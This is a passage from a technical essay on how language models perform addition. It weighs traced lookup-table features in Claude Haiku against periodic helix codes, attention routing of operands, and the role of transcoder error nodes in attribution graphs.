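This result also applies to sparse features, because a transcoder feature is a linear reading followed by a threshold. A clean "_6" feature can therefore exist only where the groups are linearly separable. Haiku's "_6" and "_9" features suggest that it represents last digits in a usable form, whatever the code is called.

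Periodic codes make addition easier. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues proposed FoNE, which writes base-10 sines and cosines into a model's number encodings by hand, and Fu and colleagues report that it improves arithmetic learning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) notes that addition becomes a simple local operation on such a code. But a model could have a periodic code and still add in some other way.

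### The helix and the Clock

In February 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to show that models add on the circles as well as storing numbers there. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

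with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the data, places these nine quantities in the model's much larger space. A circle together with a straight line makes a helix, hence the name.

To test the fit, they took pairs of prompts that differed in the first number. They ran the model on the wrong prompt, replaced the vector at the first number with the one from the right prompt, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. Then they repeated this with approximations in place of the real vector. The figures for GPT-J, at whichever layer gave the largest effect, were:

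| Vector put in at the first number | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovers about 86% of the full effect. It does better than the first nine principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it is more than a good compression. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect. The missing 14% is information about the number that the helix does not capture, and the helix misses more on other tasks. It does worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$.

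Kantamneni and Tegmark call their account of addition the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J needs only about 1% of its neurons to get 80% of the prompts right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the pre-activation of each of these neurons with a fitted combination of linear and periodic terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

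A more serious gap lies in the middle of the account. Adding two angles means multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence of circles in the MLPs' inputs and outputs. They suspect that the MLPs use identities like this one to get from one to the other, but they could not isolate the multiplication in the model. A table of digit pairs could do this instead, so the traced circuit may supply the step that the Clock account lacks.

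The account is also weaker for Llama, where the helix for $a+b$ explained less of the last token's effect than in the other two models. The researchers suggest that Llama may use additional algorithms because its MLPs have a different design.

GPT-J's errors are consistent with the model getting the last digit from either a circle or a table. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that required a carry. With either method, a model that gets the last digit and the rough size separately would make this kind of error.

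### The sum 36+59 in residues

A residue is what remains after division by the period. Worked out this way, the sum becomes four smaller ones:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Residues added | Residue of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 sits at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. A full turn doesn't change the position, so the sum lands at 180 degrees, the position of 5, and no carry is needed. The identity above gives the same result: the cosine of the sum is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or −1, and only 180 degrees has a cosine of −1.

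With perfect precision, the period-100 row would make the others redundant, at least for sums below 100. But a unit on that circle is only 3.6 degrees, so an error of 11 degrees would turn 95 into 92. On the period-10 circle a unit is 36 degrees, and the same error is less than a third of the way to the next digit. In a noisy network, the period-100 circle therefore gives a rough size and the period-10 circle gives the last digit, as "sum ~92" and "sum = _5" do in Haiku. Straight lines have the same precision problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100.

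The modulo-10 step and the lookup table do the same job. Let $L_{ij}$ be 1 when the two numbers end in $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{10}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{10}\end{pmatrix} = \sum_{i=0}^{9}\sum_{j=0}^{9} L_{ij}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{10}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{10}\end{pmatrix}$$

For 36+59, the only nonzero term is the one for 6 and 9, and it points to 180 degrees. If the "_6 + _9" feature writes the vector for 5, and every other entry writes the vector for the ones digit of its own sum, the table gives the same result as the rotation. An observer who saw only this step's inputs and outputs could not tell the two methods apart. Internally, the rotation needs four products of coordinates, while the table needs 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits does not matter.

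A table entry can even be built from waves. The quantity

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10}$$

reaches 2 only when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9. If either digit is off by one, it is at most 1.81. A feature with this pre-activation and a threshold of 1.9 has exactly the grid of isolated points that marks a lookup-table feature on an operand plot. So a lattice on the plot does not count against a periodic code.

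### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

The best evidence that a large model computes on such circles comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions like "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. It does this even though earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, which would let it move six places round from August.

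To find where this happens, the researchers looked for small subspaces of the residual stream, of up to 16 dimensions, that held one quantity each. They trained a matrix $R$ to pick out a subspace, then overwrote that part of one run's vector $h_o$ with the same part from another run, $h_c$:

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^T h_c - R^T h_o\right)$$

If $R$ holds the starting month, Llama should now answer as if the question had begun with the other month. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, this worked for both inputs in 93% to 99% of cases on months, weekdays and hours. After that MLP, only the result was cleanly separable. For plain sums, the output was just as easy to find, at 97%, but the success rates for the two inputs were only 62% and 64%. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the numbers are already partly fused by then. The split between inputs before layer 18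 and a sum after it is therefore less clear for prompts like 36+59 than for the calendar questions.

They then moved results between tasks. Putting the result of 6+8 into a question about months should make Llama answer February. Such swaps into month questions worked about as often as Llama answers those questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, putting the result of a month question into a plain sum made Llama produce the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The extra 100 is consistent with a periodic code, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. When Llama had named the wrong month, the swap still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

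The periods they found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, with no special role for 12 or 7. In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, fall into groups that each handle one period. Zeroing these 28 cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%, and most of the new errors came where both numbers were large. Two of the 28 neurons handle parity. Removing them moved probability on the month questions to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which supports the idea that small circles refine a rough estimate.

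The steering experiment is weaker evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on plain sums, then used them to set a new sum during the calendar questions, and the answers shifted to match. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of the study, calls the story compelling but incomplete for this reason in a footnote. If later layers took the sum from these circles alone, changing the angle at normal size should be enough. That it wasn't suggests that Llama also has the sum in another form, which the enlarged circles overrode. Removing the 28 neurons is a fairer test because it adds nothing unnatural, and the effect was large.

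Some of these neurons look like entries in a lookup table. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs is gated, meaning it takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. In one neuron on the hours task, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. Their product depends on a particular pair of residues, much as "_6 + _9" does. On the calendar tasks, the two readings respond to different inputs in about 17 of the 28 neurons. On plain sums, both readings respond to both numbers.

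Gating also weakens the parallelogram constraint, which assumes that a neuron applies its nonlinear function to a single weighted sum. Suppose a gated neuron's first reading is +1 when the first number is 1 and −1 when it is 2, and its second reading is +1 when the second number is 4 and −1 when it is 3. SiLU turns the first reading into 0.73 or −0.27, and multiplying by the second reading gives 0.73 for 1+4, 0.27 for 2+3, −0.73 for 1+3 and −0.27 for 2+4. The output is positive for both sums that equal 5 and negative for the other two, which the constraint rules out for an ordinary neuron. Transcoder features are still subject to the constraint, so a transcoder trained on Llama might need a lookup step that Llama can do without. Ameisen and colleagues describe the neurons of their own models as applying a nonlinear function to a sum. If so, Haiku's neurons cannot produce this pattern.

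### Why sparse features may break up a circle

A transcoder's sparsity penalty favours fewer active features, so training pushes it towards a table even if the model uses a circle. Feature activations cannot be negative, so describing a circle by its two coordinates takes four features, one for each direction along each axis, and two of them would be active for most numbers. With ten features that each respond to one digit, only one needs to be active at a time.

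Researchers have seen this happen in sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders but learn to reproduce their own input. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that on an artificial circle these networks can slightly lower their loss by "tiling" it with many features that are each active on a small arc. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds much the same with shapes from real language models, including the circle of weekdays. Each feature covers a patch that overlaps with neighbouring patches, and only the whole group of features represents the shape.

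Such a group is hard to notice in an attribution graph, because the graph has nodes only for features that are active on one prompt. The graph for 36+59 includes "_6 + _9" but not "_7 + _9" or "_6 + _8", its neighbours on the circle. The operand plots and global weights cover all the sums, but they also show each feature separately. These limits don't make the graph wrong about 36+59, but a reader could learn every entry in the table without finding out that a few simple products would generate them all.

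### How the circuit-tracing researchers respond

Ameisen and colleagues regard Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock account as complementary to their own, which started from computational steps rather than representations. They interpret the transcoder's features as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the same method. Some of the important features have operand plots like those of the GPT-J neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with thresholded sums of periodic functions. Ameisen and colleagues concede that transcoder features are not guaranteed to divide up the computation in the simplest way, and that some of the less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be artefacts of an underlying periodic code.

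Their objection is that features for numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, cannot be described in Fourier terms, which they take as a sign that the helix leaves something out. Whether this objection works depends on the periodic code. A threshold on a circle with period 100 can pick out 90 to 99, but it will also pick out 190 to 199, which don't begin with 9. Levy and Geva's digit-wise code handles these features better, because a 9 on the hundreds circle and a 5 on the tens circle together identify 950 to 959. The features are therefore good evidence that the helix's four periods are an incomplete account, but much weaker evidence against periodic codes in general.

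### Two descriptions, or a missed mechanism?

Haiku's behaviour so far does not settle the question. In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one final digit. If such a feature supplied the whole period-10 vector for its digit, the reversal would move the digit halfway round the circle, from 9 to 4 or from 6 to 1. Both sums would then end in 0, but Haiku answered 91 and 98. The prediction is rough, because the features may supply only part of the vector and may also write to other circles. Still, the periodic account explains these two answers no better than the table did.

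A better test would apply both methods to the same model, which none of these studies did. It could start with the decoder vectors of the lookup-table features. If the graph and the circles describe the same mechanism, these vectors should form ten groups, one for each last digit of the sum, spaced evenly around a circle, and the features together should reproduce most of the periodic signal in the MLP's output. If much of that signal is in the reconstruction error instead, the graph is missing part of the mechanism.

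A second test would rotate the period-10 code for 59 by one step at its natural size, so that the 9 becomes a 0, with the matching change on the smaller circles. Both accounts predict an answer ending in 6, with "_6 + _9" switching off and "_6 + _0" switching on. If the model's answer changed but the features did not, or if the replacement model's answer differed from the original model's after the same rotation, the features would not be tracking the computation. A smaller rotation could also distinguish a table from a Clock. The Clock's output should rotate smoothly with its input, whereas the output of a table with sharp thresholds should jump, though a table with overlapping entries might look smooth too.

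GPT-J is the closer comparison to Haiku because it has ordinary MLPs and a well-studied helix. Llama 3.1 8B is also a natural candidate because researchers have already identified 28 of its addition neurons. But its gated neurons can do things that Haiku's apparently cannot, so a mismatch in Llama might be weak evidence about Haiku.

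## The view that the missing step is how attention gathers the operands

The lookup table and the Clock both start after attention has brought information about 36 and 59 to the "=" token. On a third view of the traced circuit, the most important gap is in this earlier step, because the attribution graph shows what the attention heads carried to "=" but not why they attended to those two tokens.

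Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that this problem makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases, though they do not count 36+59 among them.

### What a fixed attention weight hides

Suppose a head copies a vector $v$ from an earlier token to "=" with attention weight $\alpha$, so that it contributes $\alpha v$. A change elsewhere in the prompt can alter both factors, and the contribution then changes by

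$$\Delta(\alpha v) = \alpha\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta\alpha + \Delta\alpha\,\Delta v$$

The graph covers only the first term, because $\Delta\alpha$ is always zero when attention is frozen. If a word affects the answer only by changing where a head attends, the graph has no edge for that effect, however large it is.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their graph, "National" has minimal influence on the output. They suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph cannot show.

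### "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question

In two of their own counterexamples, the missing part is most of the explanation. The first is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output. This is correct, but it explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier.

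The usual explanation is induction, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came next. Here the head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. The graph leaves out this match. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain induction in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, so their method is arguably a step backwards in this respect.

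The second example asks in what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B, according to the graph because of features that mark the text following "(b)". This explains where the letter came from, but not how the model selected 1945. The researchers found by hand three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They conjecture that the final token attends to the option marked as correct and picks up its letter there, but they mention other possibilities and say there is a lot about this case they don't understand. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later returned to both examples in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), using QK attributions, which break an attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

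In both examples, nearly the whole task is finding the right token, which the model then only has to copy. A sum requires much more, because the model still has to add the two numbers after gathering them. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies in which attention is not the crux of the computation. This is plausible for 36+59, but we cannot confirm it from the graph, which would look the same whether the heads found the numbers by a trivial rule or a complicated one.

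### Why the interventions could not reveal a routing effect

The experiments on 36+59 cannot confirm it either, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed there too. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't show how a perturbation might have changed those patterns. They also froze attention in both models when they compared 18L more broadly with its local replacement model.

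Fixing the attention pattern weakens one of the best results of those experiments, the separation between the last-digit path and the size path. If heads at "=" attend to 59 partly because of the "_9" feature there, suppressing that feature in a freely running model would lower the attention weight on 59. Less information from that token, including its size, would then reach "=", which would disrupt both paths. The experiments could not have detected this dependence because the pattern was fixed.

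The dependence may well not exist, since a head that attends to numbers in general would work equally well for 59 and 58. But the published result shows only that the paths are separate when the attention pattern is held fixed. Repeating the suppressions with attention free to change would test whether they are also separate when the model runs normally.

After the researchers suppressed "_6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. Because the researchers had fixed where the heads attended, this cannot have happened through heads shifting their attention from 36 to 59 and retrieving the 9 twice.

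### Which heads carry the numbers

For evidence about the routing itself, one has to turn to open models, in which researchers have replaced or removed the outputs of attention layers and heads. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied GPT-J with pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. They saved the output of one component on the first question, inserted it while the model processed the second, and measured how far the prediction moved from the second answer $r'$ towards the first answer $r$:

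$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

Here $P$ is a probability without the intervention, and $P^*$ is the same probability with it. At the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 both had large effects.

They then used pairs of problems with equal results, such as 25+7 and 14+18, to separate carrying the operands from computing the result. On a logarithmic scale, the late MLPs at the last token had accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, but this share fell to 4.4% when the results were equal. The distribution of attention's effect across the layers hardly changed and still peaked at layer 13. This is good evidence that the attention layers carry the operands and the MLPs produce the result, and it fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's later account of the same model.

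Swapping outputs can show that a component carries enough information to shift the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) points out that swapping does not strictly establish that the model needs the component. Researchers have to remove the component to establish that.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied individual heads in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They compared sentences like "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions in which an irrelevant word replaced "plus". Fewer than 5% of the heads had a significant effect, and these attended strongly to the numbers and operators. Accuracy fell by around 70% when the researchers disabled the key heads and MLPs.

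Their comparison is more relevant to routing than the one in GPT-J, because they keep the numbers the same and remove only the instruction to add. But they replaced each head's entire output, so the effect could mean either that a head attends elsewhere when "plus" is missing or that it attends to the same tokens and gets different information from them.

The most detailed picture is of Llama-3-8B. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little communication between tokens the model needs to do mental arithmetic. For the first 15 of its 32 layers they cut off communication by replacing the vector at each position $t$ with an average:

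$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[x_t(\mathbf{x}') \mid x'_t = x_t\right]$$

The average runs over prompts $\mathbf{x}'$ of the same form that have the same token at $t$ but different numbers elsewhere. The vector at 36 can therefore still reflect that the token is 36 and that it is the first number in a sum, but not which number follows. After these layers, every token except the last could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text. The last token could attend to everything, but only for a few layers.

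Two such layers were enough for sums of three numbers. This stripped-down model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. The two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0), have 64 heads in total, and accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of them. Three of the remaining five each attended to one of the numbers: head 21 in layer 16 to the first, head 13 in layer 15 to the second and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. With only these three left, the model got 64.5% of the sums right. Removing the head for the second number cut this to 8.5%.

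The same layers matter in the complete model. When Mamidanna and colleagues changed only layer 15, stopping the last token from attending to earlier ones, performance fell sharply on every task they tried.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary with sums of two numbers of up to three digits. Replacing the last token's vector with one from another prompt never transferred that prompt's answer at any layer up to 16, but always did from layer 17 on. Removing attention from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero, while removing it from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. (The paper's text puts this second boundary one layer earlier than its table does.) Yan counts layers from 1, so the last layer in which attention is necessary is the same as in the earlier study.

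Gathering the operands is therefore a short step in Llama-3-8B, and a handful of heads can do most of it. In GPT-J, by contrast, the best stripped-down model for two-number sums needed eight layers of transfer and kept only 64.7% of the full model's correct answers. For Pythia-6.9B, the best such model needed seven layers and kept 62.0%.

### The case for simple routing

A defender of the traced circuit can argue that in a format like "a+b=" the heads need only a simple rule, such as attending to the numbers on either side of the plus sign. The averaging experiment supports this for Llama. When the last token first attends to earlier tokens in layer 15, its vector is an average over all possible operands, so its query contains no information about the numbers in the prompt. The key at each number depends on that number and the form of the prompt, but not on the other numbers. Since the stripped-down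 model nearly always succeeds on three-number sums, its layer 15 heads do not need to compare the operands to find them. The argument is weaker for layer 16, because the last token has already received some of the operands by then.

Mamidanna and colleagues also found that four of the most important heads were the same for A+B+C and A+B−C, including all three that attend to single operands. This suggests that the heads attend to numbers in particular places regardless of the operation. It doesn't show whether they attend to the first number, the number before the first sign or a certain position in the text, but in a fixed format these are all the same place.

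Some routing errors also leave a sum unchanged. The model can swap the two numbers, since 59+36 equals 36+59, or pair the tens digits with the wrong last digits, since 39+56 is also 95. It only has to count each digit once, with the right place value. Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature, which accepts its digits in either order, would fit a circuit that discards the order of the operands. A subtraction circuit would have to keep that order, because swapping the operands changes the result.

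So a complete explanation of the attention in "calc: 36+59=" might add only a sentence to the published account. But the evidence comes from Llama, and it is weaker for the bare format "A+B=" than for longer sums. On "A+B=", the stripped-down model kept 85.4% of the full model's correct answers, so a fair number of sums depend on something it lacks. Simple routing is still an assumption for Haiku, though a reasonable one.

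### A prompt with one number too many

The assumption is much less safe when the prompt contains a number that the model should ignore. The answer to "36+59=" is 95, and so is the answer to a prompt that defines a=36, b=59 and c=12 and then asks for a+b. But in the second prompt the model has to leave out the 12, and only the letters in the question indicate which numbers to add.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the final token has attention scores of 4 for 36, 4 for 59 and 1 for 12. Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Suppose also that each number has one active feature with an activation of 5, and that the feature's vector, after passing through the head's OV circuit, has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of some target feature. The middle column below shows the resulting edges into the target. The right-hand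 column shows the edges if the question asks for a+c and the scores for 59 and 12 are swapped.

| Source | Edge for a+b | Edge for a+c |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at 36 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Feature at 59 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Feature at 12 | 0.06 | 1.22 |

Pruning would probably remove the edge of 0.06. The graph for a+b would then show 36 and 59 feeding the sum, much as in the graph for "36+59=", but it would not show why 12 played no part. Comparing the graphs for a+b and a+c would show that changing a letter had moved an edge, but neither graph would show how, because the letter acts through the attention scores.

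The model might instead first copy 36 to the "a" in the question and 59 to the "b", then gather both values from there. The graph would then be more informative, because it could show features for the two values at the later letters. But it would still have the "Aunt Sally" problem one step earlier. It would show 36 arriving at the second "a", but not that the first "a" was the reason.

One could test how much the model's choice of operands depends on attention patterns by recording all of them on the a+b prompt and imposing them on the a+c prompt. If the model then answered 95, the sum of a and b, instead of the correct 48, the patterns alone would be enough to determine which numbers it adds.

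The closest published comparison is in *All for One*, whose researchers tried the same stripped-down Llama-3-8B on other ways of asking for a sum:

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Correct answers that the stripped-down model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "A+B=" | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python code that defines a and b and prints a+b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

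The full model solves nearly all of these, including the last two formats, so those formats seem to need some communication that the stripped-down model lacks. The two-stage route is one candidate, because averaging over the operands erases any value that the "a" in "a+b" may have picked up in the early layers, and that token can no longer attend to the number in the later layers.

This is only suggestive, because Mamidanna and colleagues did not isolate routing as the cause. They attribute the failure more generally to missing components for understanding language and code. Their prompts also contain no third number for the model to ignore.

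Stolfo and colleagues tested a prompt that included an irrelevant number but required no addition. It gave the quantities of two items that a person owns and asked for one of them. Among GPT-J's MLPs, those at the word for the requested item had the largest effect on the answer. That word determines which quantity is relevant but doesn't supply the number itself. It could do this by changing where the last token attends, but the experiment did not test this.

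### Harder routing, and the graphs that exist

Long sums make routing harder because the model has to collect every number exactly once. If some signs are negative, it also has to keep each sign with its number. Llama-3-8B gets 99.4% of A+B+C right but only 29.6% of A−B+C. Routing may not be the reason for this gap. The similar Llama-3.1-8B gets 97.7% of A−B+C right.

Another difficulty is aligning digits. Haiku reads 36 as one token, but Mamidanna and colleagues note that models such as Qwen and Gemma split numbers into single digits. Attention then has to bring together digits with the same place value. In 136+59, the 5 belongs with the 3, although the 5 is the first digit of its number and the 3 is the second. The model cannot determine the place value of the 1 at that token, because it has no access to later tokens and the number might turn out to be 13 or 136. It has to compute the place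 value at a later token, and the result has to affect which digits it combines.

In word problems, the surrounding text determines which numbers matter and what to do with them. The difference between carrying a number and choosing which number to carry is clearest here, because a problem can mention many quantities that are irrelevant to the answer.

The published graphs include few tests of these difficulties. The sample prompts for 18L that Ameisen and colleagues list with graphs include "5 + 3 =", which has the simple format, and the sequence "7 14 21 28 35", which continues with 42. The sequence has five numbers, but the last one and the step size are enough to continue it. The journal citation in the companion paper is a harder case because Haiku has to use the volume number rather than another number nearby, and the researchers did not explain how it selects the right one. Kamath and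 colleagues have since looked at attention to an operand in a prompt where Haiku has to check whether 18+5=23.

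## How much of the answer passes through error nodes

Most of the addition happens in the MLPs after information about 36 and 59 reaches the "=" token. The transcoder's features only approximate the MLPs' outputs, and error nodes supply the difference. The traced circuit is close to a full account of this stage if the error nodes contribute little to the answer, 95. If they contribute a lot, the lookup table and the size estimate may be only the interpretable part of how Haiku adds.

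### From reconstruction error to wrong answers

Ameisen and colleagues reported a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku, the model in the 36+59 graph. If this is a ratio of squared lengths, like the training loss, Haiku's error vector is typically almost half as long as the MLP output it corrects ($\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$), and 18L's is about a third as long.

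An error's effect on a later feature depends on its direction as well as its length. The feature responds to only one direction in the residual stream, that of its encoder vector. A short error along that direction can switch the feature on, even though a much longer error at right angles to it would contribute nothing.

Running the uncorrected replacement model, which leaves the errors out, is a more direct way to test whether they matter. Its most likely next token matched 18L's on 50% of the prompts, which came from the Pile, a public collection of text. One prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", which 18L continues with "coupled".

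The test is harder than one on all tokens would be, because the researchers left out tokens that 18L predicted with high confidence. When a model's top token has a probability of 60%, the second may be close behind, and a small error can swap the two. Haiku gets every two-digit sum right, and the correct answer may be far more probable than the next one, in which case only larger errors would change it. But the features for "sum ~92" favour 94 and 96 almost as much as 95, so the margin may depend on a few features for the last digit.

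The researchers did not report how many two-digit sums the replacement model gets right without corrections. That number would be better evidence of whether the features can add than any of the averages.

### Tracing influence back from the answer

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues estimate the role of the errors from the graph itself. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$, in which the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. (They also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero.)

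Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path. The matrix $A^2$ contains the combined strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The series has finitely many terms because every edge leads forward through the model, so every path ends. The row of $B$ for an output node lists every other node's influence on that output. If the graph has several output nodes, the researchers average their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

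One can think of this as a random walk. Start at the answer and go backwards, choosing among the incoming edges in proportion to their size. Neither tokens nor error nodes have incoming edges, so the walk always ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token:

$$R = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{logit},\,i}$$

The error nodes account for the remaining $1-R$.

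The completeness score is about single steps instead of whole paths. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and let $\omega_t$ be the node's influence on the output, with the output itself counting as 1. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t \omega_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

where $t$ runs over the nodes that have incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as giving more "partial credit", because a feature whose own origins are unclear still counts as explained input to the next node.

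A graph with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the answer's logit gets 0.7 of its input from a feature F and 0.3 from an error node, while F gets 0.8 from a token and 0.2 from another error node. Three paths lead to the answer:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → F → logit | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Error node → F → logit | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Error node → logit | 0.30 |

Only the first path starts at a token, so the replacement score is 0.56. The completeness score uses a weight of 1 for the logit and 0.7 for F, which gives (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / 1.7, or about 0.74. In total, 44% of the influence on the answer starts at an error node, even though neither the logit nor F gets more than 30% of its input from errors.

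The replacement score falls as paths get longer. If every node on a path gets a share $c$ of its input from features or tokens, the share that avoids error nodes over $k$ edges is $c^k$. With $c=0.8$, this is 64% after two edges and 33% after five.

### What the published scores show

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone":

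| Transcoder for 18L, 10 million features | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have almost equal completeness scores, so errors supply about a fifth of the input at each step in both. The large gap in their replacement scores could come almost entirely from path length. On another prompt, the Copenhagen analogy, the average path from a token to the answer was 2.3 edges long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the published replacement scores. The lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the match is partly luck, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

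This makes the advantage of the cross-layer transcoder harder to interpret. Its features skip over layers, which shortens the paths and leaves fewer places for errors to enter. If the original model goes through the extra steps, the higher replacement score comes partly from leaving them out. The score measures how well the graph connects the prompt to the answer, so a graph can score well without following the steps the model takes.

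Newer transcoders score better. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their open transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" has a replacement score of 0.77 on GPT-2. These transcoders still miss 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so a score can be higher than the telephone prompt's even when reconstruction is no better than in Haiku. The models and prompts are too different for a direct comparison. The two average scores also fit the path-length rule badly, since a completeness of 0.95 would need paths of more than four edges to give a replacement score of 0.8. Draye and colleagues reduce reconstruction error as a proxy for raising the replacement score, because optimizing the score directly gave unstable and noisy results.

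None of these figures is for a sum. The text of Ameisen and colleagues' paper gives neither score for 36+59 or for "5 + 3 =", one of the sample prompts for 18L, and the plotted averages come from 260 passages of ordinary text. It is therefore unknown how much of the influence on Haiku's answer of 95 starts at error nodes. The telephone prompt is no substitute, since completing a stock phrase may need quite different features from adding.

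Researchers outside Anthropic can compute such a score for an open model. Lin (2025) announced open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and a version of *circuit-tracer* that supports them, in the Neuronpedia blog post *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The post gives no scores for sums either.

### Why a share of influence is not a share of explanation

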